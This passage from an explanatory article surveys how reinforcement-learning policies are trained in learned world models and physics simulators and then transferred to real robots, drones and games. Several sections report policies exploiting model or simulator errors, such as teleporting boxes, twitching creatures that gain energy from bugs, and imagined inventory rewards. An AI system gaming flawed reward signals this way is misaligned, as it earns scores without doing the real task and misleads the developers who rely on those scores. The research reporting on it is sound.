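| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 is the third agent with practice inside the world model added, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of that practice. The practice made no real difference to the early items, which the clone almost always obtained anyway, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. In successful games, the agent also obtained the iron pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0.

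Learning to predict the game had already helped before this practice began. The clone based on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of games, compared with 0.6 per cent for the clone trained from scratch. Part of that difference may come from extra data, since the world model learned from the whole collection, while the clone trained from scratch learned only from selected parts.

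Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven games, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. It was clearly better than agents trained to imitate the recorded players, but not than experienced players, who find a diamond in about 20 minutes on average. The Doom controller's recordings were much easier to outperform because they came from random play.

A person tested Dreamer 4's world model by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and succeeded at 14. In the larger version of an earlier model, Oasis, the person completed only five, partly because Oasis added large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model could still use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes changed into others. A policy could in principle exploit such changes to collect imagined rewards, but this would not have raised its score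 in the actual game.

### Robots that exploit learned models

Learned models are attractive for robots because contact between objects is hard to simulate with hand-written physics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained their first world model on 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot, and the policy soon exploited its errors. In one rollout, the box teleported into the hand's grasp when the hand moved into a lifting pose. In another, the hand drew the box towards it from a distance.

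The team used these exploits to find the model's errors. They ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the results. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings. The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts and a cloned policy in seven, which is too small a difference to show that either was better. The difference was clearer for a four-legged robot that had to push a cube into a goal. The policy trained in the world model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, whereas the clone brought the cube close to the goal in six but never fully inside.

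Policies trained in a smaller world model failed every attempt on the real robots. On the humanoid task, the smaller model's repeated predictions differed from one another by only about 28 per cent as much as they differed from reality, compared with 67 per cent for the larger model. A penalty based on the variation between predictions would therefore have greatly underestimated the smaller model's errors.

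The choice of recordings also affects a learned model's accuracy. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared video models trained on human demonstrations with models trained on a robot's own unsupervised play. Models trained on the demonstrations, which mostly showed success, often predicted success when the real robot would have failed. With six hours of recordings of each kind, the models trained on robot play predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions more accurately.

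Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning inside the models to improve a policy cloned from fewer than ten demonstrations. Training in the model built from play data raised success on the real robot by up to 65 per cent. In the model built from demonstrations, the policy began to exploit failures that the model wrongly counted as successes, and its real success rate fell. These results cover only two tasks. In a broader test of 18 policies, success rates predicted by the play model correlated at 0.88 with those on the real robot, so the model was a useful guide to which policies were better.

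A model that is accurate at the start of training can become less reliable as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore retrains its world model on attempts by each updated policy. It also trains the model on failed attempts that nearly succeed, which video models often get wrong.

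*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score how unrealistic each imagined rollout is, and uses the score to reduce the effect of bad predictions on the policy. But a policy might exploit the scoring model's errors too, as Tien and colleagues' policies did with a similar penalty.

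## Robots trained in simulation and tested on hardware

Engineers usually train robots in hand-written physics simulators rather than learned models. These simulators also contain errors, and optimisers have exploited those errors for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring designs with small random changes. Some of these designs were simulated creatures that scored well because of faulty physics. For example, some of Karl Sims's swimming creatures evolved a rapid twitch that gained speed from errors in the simulation rather than by pushing against the water. In another case, creatures evolved simpler bodies, which caused the simulator to advance time in larger steps and made its calculations less accurate.

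Such tricks can work because a simulator computes motion in short time steps, and the simplest method, Euler's method, can add energy that has no physical source. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and reaches 2.7 times its correct value after 100 steps. A creature can gain more of this false energy by twitching faster, which raises ω, or by forcing the simulator to take larger steps, which raises h.

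Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treated such results as bugs to fix and passed the stories on by word of mouth. The published record therefore probably understates how often this happened.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey suggested training robots in deliberately simple simulations with random noise in the sensors and motors, so that a policy could not depend on small details the simulator might get wrong. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, build on this idea by randomising the physics itself, and derive how much an optimiser's score will be inflated.

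### Simulation optimization bias

An engineer rarely knows a robot's exact friction, masses and delays. The training program can instead draw these settings at random from plausible ranges, and each draw gives one simulated world, w. Let J(π, w) be the average return of policy π in world w, and let Ĵₙ(π) be its average over n sampled worlds. Training looks for the policy with the highest Ĵₙ. The simulation optimization bias is

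bias = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max E[J(π, w)],

where both maxima run over the policies and E is the average over random draws. The first term is the best score that training can expect to find. The second is the best average that any policy really achieves.

Suppose there are only two possible worlds, both equally likely, and three policies.

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | True average |
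|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Policy C has the best true average, 6. If the program samples one world, it always finds a policy that scores 10, so the bias is 4. If it samples two, half the time it draws the same world twice and again finds a policy that scores 10. The other half of the time it draws both worlds, A and B each average 5, and C is best with 6. The expected best score is therefore 8, and the bias is 2.

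Every return here is exact, so luck comes from which worlds the program draws, whereas in the ten-policy example at the start it came from noise in each measurement.

The bias can never be negative. Whichever worlds the program draws, the highest score is at least as high as C's score in those worlds. The average highest score must therefore be at least C's true average, and the same argument holds for whichever policy is truly best. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that

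E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

for any convex function f, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. Taking the maximum of several scores is a convex function of those scores. The bias is zero only if the truly best policy also comes top, or ties for top, in every sample the program could draw.

Similar reasoning shows that sampling more worlds never increases the expected bias. A single policy used in two worlds can't score higher on average than two policies, each chosen for one of those worlds. Each added world requires a further compromise, which lowers the best score towards the true one.

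### The optimality gap

The bias measures how misleading the score is, but not how good the chosen policy is. To measure the policy's quality, Muratore and colleagues use the optimality gap, the best true average minus the chosen policy's true average. Both the bias and the gap can be calculated exactly in the three-policy example.

| Worlds sampled | Expected best score | Bias | Chosen policy's true average | Optimality gap |
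|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 1.25 | 5.375 | 0.625 |

The total disappointment is the bias plus the gap. With one sampled world, the engineer expects 10 and gets 5, a disappointment of 5. Bias accounts for 4 of that, and the gap, which comes from choosing the wrong policy, accounts for 1.

The third row shows that a smaller bias does not always mean a better policy. The bias is smaller than with two draws, but the choice is worse. Three draws can never split evenly between the two worlds, so either A or B always scores at least 6.67 and beats C. With many more draws, the gap shrinks towards zero.

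### When to stop training

An engineer cannot calculate the optimality gap of a real policy, because that would require the best possible policy and its average over every possible world. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit instead:

1. Train a candidate policy in a set of randomly drawn worlds.
2. Draw several new sets of worlds. For each set, start from the candidate and train it further to produce a reference policy.
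3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy in the worlds where the reference trained, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both.
4. From these differences, calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average shortfall.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of worlds, for example by doubling it, and start again.

The reference policies have a deliberate advantage in the comparison, because each has trained in the test worlds and the candidate has not. Suppose the candidate is policy C, whose true gap is zero. A reference policy trained in one world will score 10 there, so C appears to fall short by 4. With two worlds per reference, the apparent shortfall averages 2. These shortfalls equal the bias. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, the estimated gap equals the true gap plus the bias, so a low estimate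 means that both are low. With a threshold of 3, the algorithm would reject C when each reference trains in one world and accept it when each trains in two.

The proof requires reference policies that are the best possible for their worlds, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee. If training gets stuck, the references may be as poor as the candidate, making the candidate's shortfall look small. When a reference does worse than the candidate in some world, SPOTA substitutes a better reference if it has one and otherwise counts the difference as zero. The method also needs a lot of computation, most of which goes into policies that nobody will use.

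### Tests on a ball-balancer and a cart-pole

The pole-balancing clones of the 1990s controlled only simulated carts, but Muratore and colleagues tested their policies on a physical cart-pole and a physical ball-balancer, a plate that two motors tilt to bring a ball to its centre. They trained every policy in simulation and made no adjustments on the hardware. On the ball-balancer, each policy had 40 four-second attempts, five from each of eight starting positions. On the cart-pole, each policy had ten attempts to keep the pole balanced for eight seconds after a separate controller had swung it up.

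Policies trained in a single simulated world, with the manufacturer's value for every setting, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in every cart-pole trial and all but two ball-balancer trials. Policies trained in many random worlds succeeded in most cases on both machines, whether they were trained with SPOTA or with EPOpt, an older method that concentrates on the worlds where the policy does worst. The tests are therefore good evidence for randomizing the simulator, but weaker evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, which EPOpt lacks.

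All the policies lost more performance on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to the contact between the cart's plastic gear and its track. The gear was heavily worn, and none of the simulated worlds included this wear.

### Flaws that every simulated world shares

The worn gear illustrates the main limit of the derivation, which assumes that the real robot is drawn from the same ranges as the simulated worlds. If the real robot falls outside those ranges, the formula does not apply.

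Suppose the example also includes a policy D, which earns 20 in both worlds by vibrating against the floor in a way that the physics engine wrongly turns into forward motion. The highest average over all possible worlds is now 20. The best score in any sample of worlds is also 20, so the bias is zero. D's optimality gap is zero too, and SPOTA would accept D immediately, even though it might earn nothing on a real floor.

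Simulation optimization bias therefore measures how much a policy overfits to the sampled worlds, which drawing more worlds can fix, but not how much it exploits an error built into all of them. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a simulator's parameter ranges cover a real machine, and that no method existed for predicting how well a policy would transfer to an unknown distribution of worlds.

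### Domain randomization and what it costs

Domain randomization means training a policy across many versions of a simulator. At the start of each attempt, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction, motor delay and sensor noise. For a robot with a camera, it may also change colours, textures and lighting. The policy usually doesn't receive these values as input, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range.

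Randomizing the simulator's settings during training can remove an exploit that works only under particular settings. Suppose a walking robot has found a gait that gains speed from the simulator's contact errors, but only when the friction coefficient is between 0.50 and 0.52. If each attempt draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.3 to 0.9, the exploit will work in about one attempt in 30. An ordinary gait will then earn more reward on average, unless the exploit's reward is enormous when it works.

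A policy chosen to work across several possible worlds has a lower peak performance. In the three-policy example, an engineer who knew that the robot was in world 1 would choose A and earn 10, while one who didn't know would choose C and earn 6. EPOpt showed the same trade-off in simulation, performing somewhat worse under the manufacturer's settings but better in difficult conditions, such as low friction.

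Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, describe a choice between two strategies. Making one simulator more accurate lets the policy specialise and potentially perform better, but the policy depends more on that simulator being right. Randomizing the simulator makes transfer to hardware more likely but gives the learning algorithm a harder problem.

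### When randomization works in theory

A policy with memory can avoid much of this loss. If the returns in the example build up gradually during an attempt, the robot can begin with A, check whether its return is rising, and switch to B if not. Over a long attempt, it would earn nearly 10 in either world. A policy without memory can't do this because it can't use what happened earlier in the attempt to work out which world it is in.

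Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, turn this into a guarantee. They compare a policy trained by domain randomization with the best policy that anyone could have designed for the real robot. For a set of M possible worlds and a task of H steps, the loss is at most of the order of

D√(M³H log(MH)),

where D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a task 100 times as long has about ten times the total loss, so the loss per step is a tenth as large. If every pair of worlds behaves noticeably differently in at least one situation, the total grows even more slowly, with the cube of the logarithm of H. The robot can then identify its world early and behave almost optimally afterwards.

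The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The real robot must match one of the simulated worlds.
- Training must find the best possible policy with a memory for the randomized task, which no practical algorithm can promise.
- The robot must be able to recover from its experiments. If it has to step onto a ledge to find out whether the ledge is slippery, it may fall and never get back. Without this condition, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the length of the task.

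Friction and mass can take any value in a range, so a random draw will almost never match the real robot. In this case, Chen and colleagues also require that simulated worlds close to the real one give similar returns and that the program draws such worlds reasonably often. The main term of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing such a world, so if wider ranges reduce that probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the bound becomes ten times as loose. Widening the ranges therefore makes them more likely to include the real robot, but may weaken the guarantee for that robot.

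### Choosing the ranges

Engineers have often set the randomization ranges by hand. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) tested how much this choice matters. They trained policies for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in one simulator, Dart, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted the average and spread of each randomized setting based on the resulting policies' scores in MuJoCo.

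The adjusted ranges improved scores by an average of 102 per cent for the hopper and 80 per cent for the walker. Over five runs of each, the smallest improvements were 28 and 19 per cent. But the starting ranges were crude, and an experienced engineer would probably have chosen better ones. Every setting had the same variance of 1, whether it was a mass, a damping coefficient or the strength of gravity. The two simulators may also share simplifications that testing on a real robot would expose.

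BayRn, a method from a 2020 paper by Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, applies a similar idea to hardware. It trains a policy with one set of ranges, runs it on the real robot, and uses the return from that run to choose the next ranges. It transferred policies to a pendulum that had to swing itself upright and to a robot arm that swings a ball on a string into a cup.

BayRn keeps whichever ranges produce the policy with the highest real return. It doesn't try to match the simulator's movements to the robot's, so the chosen settings need not be the most accurate ones. For example, a robot trained with too much simulated friction might learn to push harder, which could help if its real motors are weaker than the simulated ones. Because BayRn judges policies by their real returns, a policy gains no advantage from a high simulated score earned by exploiting the simulator. But each real return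 is an average of only a few noisy attempts, so choosing the highest one brings back a small optimizer's curse.

### Swift, a racing drone

Drone-racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour. Each pilot wears a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a program that raced against three human champions on a physical track.

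Swift combines camera images with motion sensor readings to estimate where the drone is. A small neural network, the policy, turns this estimate into commands for the drone's total thrust and rate of turn, the same controls that human pilots use. The policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, not from recordings of pilots as the flight controllers of 1992 did. The simulator rewarded it for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Seeing the gate makes the position estimate more accurate.

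A policy trained only in this simulator would have performed poorly on the real drone. The simulator modelled the aerodynamics slightly wrong, and also the drone's position estimates, which drift and jump during fast flight. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore had an early policy fly the real track while an external motion-capture system measured the drone's exact position. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions to get one set of errors, and with the drone's own estimates to get another.

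The simulator's errors in predicting the drone's movement were largely repeatable, so the researchers had it look up the most similar moments in the recorded flights and adjust its predictions by the errors found there. If the drone had turned slightly less sharply than predicted at a certain speed and thrust, the corrected simulator would reduce the turn under similar conditions. The errors in the position estimate were more random, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to them and sampled plausible errors from it. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. In the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

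The corrections made the simulator more closely match one particular drone on one track, rather than randomizing it over a wide range, so the policy could specialise. Some randomness remained, but its size and pattern came from real flights.

### Races against champions

The 75-metre track had seven gates, and each race lasted three laps. The human pilots practised on it for a week beforehand, flying drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

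| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races don't alone establish that it was the better racer, since a racer facing an equal opponent would win at least that many about 21 per cent of the time. The times are stronger evidence of speed. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent. Part of that difference reflects tactics, since people sometimes slow down to protect a lead.

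Swift gained most on the human pilots at the start and in tight turns. In the Split-S, a half-loop, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift planned further ahead because its training rewarded the whole race, while people tend to plan only as far as the next gate. Swift also turned to face the next gate later than the pilots did, relying on its motion sensors until then.

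Swift's hardware differed from the human pilots' in some ways. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot beside the track cannot feel. The pilots had better cameras, which refreshed 120 times per second, compared with 30 for Swift's.

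Some older control methods, which plan a path in advance and then follow it, matched or beat Swift's approach when given simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position. Under realistic conditions their performance fell sharply, and none achieved competitive lap times. An engineer who compared the methods in an idealised simulator could easily have rejected Swift's approach, which went on to beat champions.

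### Where Swift failed

Swift lost ten races: four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a comfortable lead can take the corners more safely.

Human pilots can also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, but Swift's training did not cover recovery after a crash. It also did not cover large changes in lighting, which can alter the gates' appearance enough to make the system fail. Kaufmann and colleagues expect that training on more varied conditions would help with the lighting problem.

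These weaknesses partly reflect how Swift dealt with the differences between simulation and reality. Its corrections required flights on the race track with motion capture installed, and they depended on that particular drone and its sensors. They would be harder to obtain in a competition that gives teams little access to the track. The result is strong evidence that a policy can outperform champions on real hardware, but weaker evidence that it could do so at an unfamiliar venue.

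### An Atari player behind a camera

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much less encouraging measurement. Its test setup has the basic difficulties of a robot, though it isn't one. One computer runs the Atari game Breakout, and a second plays it using a camera aimed at the screen and a device that imitates a keyboard. The device holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. The parts cost less than 400 US dollars, excluding the computers.

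They trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learner, for ten million steps in each of three settings. The first was the ordinary emulator, the second replaced the emulator's images with camera images, and the third added the keyboard and ran the game in real time. Scores are on a scale where random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

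The table gives the average over the middle half of 100 test games.

| Test setting | Agent trained in the emulator | Agent trained in the test setting | The latter, with its view shifted by 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | 11.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Camera images, game waits for each move | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Camera and keyboard, real time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Switching to camera images was enough on its own to drop the agent trained in the emulator from more than 11 times the human level to almost random play, a loss of over 99 per cent of its score. The images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, but a person could still have played from them easily.

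The agents trained through the camera learned to play, but only at about half to two-thirds of the human level, and training took 8 to 19 days instead of a few hours. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped part of the camera image up by five pixels, both agents dropped to almost random play, so practising in the real setting had not made them robust to a small change in it. Swift's sensitivity to lighting was similar but far less severe.

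The experiment covers one game and one trained agent per setting, so it can't show how typical the numbers are. It also used a standard algorithm without domain randomization. Varying the position, brightness and sharpness of the images during training might have prevented much of the failure. The result is best read as a measurement of how large the gap can be without steps to reduce it, even for a task as simple as moving a paddle left and right.

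### The state of the methods

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a review first released in October 2025, uses "reality gap" for the differences between the simulator and the real environment, and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a policy's score. A policy that is robust to those differences can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large.

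Randomizing a few physical settings is often not enough, because simulators differ from real robots in many other ways. They tend to model objects as perfectly rigid and contacts as single points, whereas real materials bend, stick and slip. Many also model motors as delivering the requested force immediately, but real motors lag and their gears have some play. A battery's voltage drops when a robot works hardest, so less force is available during the movements that need it most. A program can simulate a weaker motor from the start of some attempts, but this does not reproduce a motor that weakens in the middle of a jump. Wear, lost messages between components and safety limits built into the hardware add further differences.

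Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into those that make the simulator more like reality and those that help the policy cope with the gap that remains. The first group includes measuring the robot's physical properties, learning corrections from real data, as Swift's developers did, and reconstructing a real scene in the simulator from photographs. Designers can also avoid what is hardest to simulate. A depth sensor, which measures distances, usually gives a smaller gap than a colour camera, and slow movements depend less on exact timing than fast ones.

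The second group includes domain randomization and several methods that build on it. One trains an adversary to push the robot at the worst moments. Another, rapid motor adaptation, trains a network to infer the hidden physical settings from the robot's recent movements. This gives the policy the kind of memory it needs under Chen and colleagues' theory. A third adds real recordings to the simulated training data.

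A simpler and very common measure is to penalise large or abrupt changes in the policy's commands. Such a penalty would have discouraged the pole-balancing clone from reversing its push at almost every time step.

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend combining these methods. They generally advise modelling everything relevant to the task, reducing the differences between the simulator and reality as far as possible, training for robustness against the rest, testing on the real robot, and then adjusting the simulator and training again. Drone racing has remained a test case for this work. The survey describes a later method that gives a learned world model exact information about the drone during training but not in flight, and reports that it worked for fast, camera-guided racing.

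One way to judge a simulator is to measure the correlation between policies' simulated and real scores. If three policies score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 in reality, the simulator overstates every score by 30 points, but the correlation is 1 and the ranking is right. If the real scores are instead 40, 50 and 60, the average overstatement is still 30 points, but the correlation is −1, and a developer who picks the policy with the best simulated score will get the one that performs worst in reality.

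A high correlation between simulated and real performance holds only for policies like those tested. If all of them walk normally, the correlation can't be used to predict how a policy that has learned to vibrate across the floor will perform on hardware. A developer who keeps optimising in the simulator may eventually find such a policy, so they need to recheck the correlation on hardware as the policies improve.

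Contact, soft materials and realistic images remain hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues are unsure whether simulation will stay a main tool for developing robots, but they do not think this depends on perfect accuracy. In some studies they review, a model that was accurate mainly around high-scoring behaviour produced better control than one fitted evenly to every situation.

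## Robots that improve on human demonstrations through real practice

Cloth, cardboard and liquids are hard to simulate, so some developers let robots practise on the real materials. A robot that practises on real shirts can't raise its score by exploiting a physics engine's errors. But most such robots first learn from teleoperation, a slow process in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely. A robot may therefore work faster than its demonstrations without being any better at handling objects than its human demonstrators.

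### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

π∗0.6, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in November 2025, is a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They then made specialised versions for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Each version learned from demonstrations of its own task and then from practice, using a method called Recap.

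The robot loses one point per time step, plus a large penalty if a person judges that the attempt failed. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining return from any moment in an attempt. If the attempt is going to succeed, the correct prediction is the negative of the number of steps left.

To judge an action, the training program compares two predictions made 50 steps apart, or about a second. The action's advantage is

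A = V(later) − V(now) − 50,

where V is the predicted return and 50 is the number of points lost in between. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 300 steps to fold. If it predicts 230 steps a second later, the advantage is −230 + 300 − 50 = 20, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 320 steps, the advantage is −70.

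The program marks an action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the practice data qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, the cloned policy was already reliable but slow, so they raised it so that only about 10 per cent did.

The policy then learns by imitation from all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot works, this input is always positive. Suppose 20 per cent of recorded attempts grip a sleeve at the seam, which earns a positive mark 80 per cent of the time, and the rest grip it in the middle, which earns one 30 per cent of the time. The seam grip then accounts for

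(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

of the positive examples. Asking for a positive action therefore doubles the use of the better grip, from 20 to 40 per cent.

Freitas and colleagues improved their flight controllers in a similar way by discarding the worst recordings. Recap instead marks each moment separately, so a failed attempt can still contribute its good moments. It also calculates advantages only for actions that a person or the robot took, which avoids the inflated values that offline reinforcement learning can give to untried actions. Its drawback is limited exploration, because new movements come only from randomness in the policy's behaviour or from people.

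### Corrections from human operators

During some practice attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over if the robot makes a mistake. The training program marks every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. As in DAgger, the corrections cover situations that the robot reached, which reduces compounding error.

Corrections work best for large mistakes. An operator who takes over disrupts the task, some operators correct better than others, and the robot cannot learn to work faster overall from a brief intervention. Amin and colleagues therefore tested practice without corrections on T-shirts and shorts, using two rounds of 300 attempts across four robots. The success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round, and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, rose by 50 per cent over the two rounds.

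In a revised version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts. It did worse on the same task than a policy trained on all three.

### Better than the clone, but not clearly better than the operators

The table compares each final policy with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice.

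| Task | Time limit | Change after practice | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% | Above 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved | Above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

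Throughput on box assembly fell in the first round of practice, then rose in the second. Most of the remaining failures on this task happened because the robot ran out of time, so the gains in speed and success overlap. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes that under a time limit, running faster can by itself raise the success rate.

None of these comparisons is with the human operators. The closest evidence is from the task with T-shirts and shorts, where Amin and colleagues mention that the policy became similar in speed to the expert operator, which made it hard for people to correct. This suggests the robot roughly matched its demonstrator on one task. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), presents superhuman performance only as something practice might eventually achieve.

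In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that with a later method, a robot could work faster than a human teleoperating it. The method involves training a small additional policy for minutes or hours on the hardest part of a task, such as inserting a connector. The company reported that this made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster.

### Faster execution without practice

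A robot can also work faster than its demonstrations without practice. The simplest way is to send a cloned policy's commands to the motors at shorter intervals. This often fails because the arm lags further behind its commands at high speed, which puts it in situations that the recordings don't cover. In *FreeSpeed* (2026), sending commands at four times the normal rate reduced success to zero on three of four real-robot tasks. A corrected method succeeded in 85 to 95 per cent of attempts at the same commanded speed.

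*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several corrections. Its policy learns the positions the arm reached, not those the operator commanded, and a more forceful controller follows them closely. The robot slows down for delicate movements, such as closing the gripper, and keeps moving while the policy computes its next actions. The table gives results from ten attempts per method on each of seven real tasks. The speed-up is for SAIL's successful attempts, relative to the average demonstration.

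| Task | Success, simple acceleration | Success, SAIL | SAIL's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 10% | 40% | 1.8× |
| Wipe a board | 90% | 70% | 3.3× |
| Put a bowl in an oven | 90% | 100% | 2.5× |
| Fold a T-shirt | 10% | 30% | 2.2× |
| Arrange fruit on a plate | 60% | 80% | 2.7× |
| Pack chicken | 40% | 90% | 2.3× |
| Serve a peach with two arms | 40% | 70% | 2.4× |

SAIL usually did better than simple acceleration, but its largest speed-up came on the one task where it succeeded less often. The hardware tests did not include the policy at normal speed, so they can't show how much the acceleration reduced reliability. In simulation, SAIL reached four times the demonstrated speed with little or no loss of success. However, the researchers had removed the simulated arm's joint torque limits, so part of that speed may have depended on forces that a real arm could not produce.

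*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) speeds up some parts of recorded human demonstrations more than others. It first trains a policy to imitate the recordings at normal speed, then samples many possible movements from that policy at each moment. Where the movements vary widely, as when an arm crosses open space, precision probably matters little, so the method speeds up that part of the recording more. Where they are similar, as when a gripper closes on a pen, it speeds up the recording less. A new policy then learns from the faster recordings.

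Across five real tasks and two types of clone, the accelerated policies succeeded in 203 of 320 attempts, compared with 176 for the originals, and finished in about 35 to 65 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that success rose partly because a shorter task requires fewer decisions, so errors have less room to compound. In another test, the robot had to pick bags off a conveyor belt running twice as fast as in the recordings. One type of clone improved from 7 successes in 30 attempts to 27, and the other from 2 to 16. This task required speed, so the acceleration clearly made the robot more capable.

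Other researchers did not reproduce the improvement in reliability. *RePace* (2026) tested DemoSpeedup and three other acceleration methods on three tasks with a different robot and policy, and every accelerated policy succeeded less often than the original. In cup stacking, for example, DemoSpeedup cut the average time of a successful attempt from 41.6 to 32.0 seconds, but the success rate fell from 71.9 to 53.1 per cent. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the original would stack the cups about 62 times per hour and the accelerated version about 60. The paper's own method, which took 21.4 seconds and succeeded 68.8 per cent of the time, would stack them about 116 times per hour.

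### Skill or a better interface?

These methods remove some of the delay caused by the control interface. Guo and colleagues observe that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggle to work as fluently through a robot as with their own hands. Operators can't feel what the robot touches, often have a blocked view of the scene, and must control a body shaped differently from theirs through equipment that responds late. They also have reason to be careful, since a demonstration is usually worth keeping only if it succeeds. *SpeedTuning* (2026) reports, for example, that putting a velcro shoe on a foot takes more than 22 seconds with a widely used teleoperation system.

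*TouchBridge* (2026) measures how much teleoperation can slow people down. A demonstration took 81.7 seconds when people teleoperated a robot, and about a seventh of that when they worked directly, wearing a capture system. If the same ratio held for SAIL's tasks, even SAIL's largest speed-up would leave the robot less than half as fast as a person working by hand. The ratio will differ between tasks, but a two- or threefold speed-up over teleoperated recordings is not evidence that a robot is faster than a person.

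The operators are consistently slow, so averaging over more demonstrations would not remove the delay. SAIL and DemoSpeedup remove it by changing the timing of the demonstrated motions. Most of their gain in speed therefore comes from undoing the interface's delays, although moving quickly without dropping things requires control that the recordings didn't supply. Researchers could separate these two sources of improvement by comparing the robot with operators trying to work as fast as possible, and with people using their own hands.

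Robots can also learn a suitable speed through practice. *SpeedAug* (2025) starts with a policy trained on recordings played at several speeds, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among those speeds. After 16 minutes of practice on a real task, throughput was 1.8 times as high and the success rate had not fallen.

### A clone that matched its expert only at normal speed

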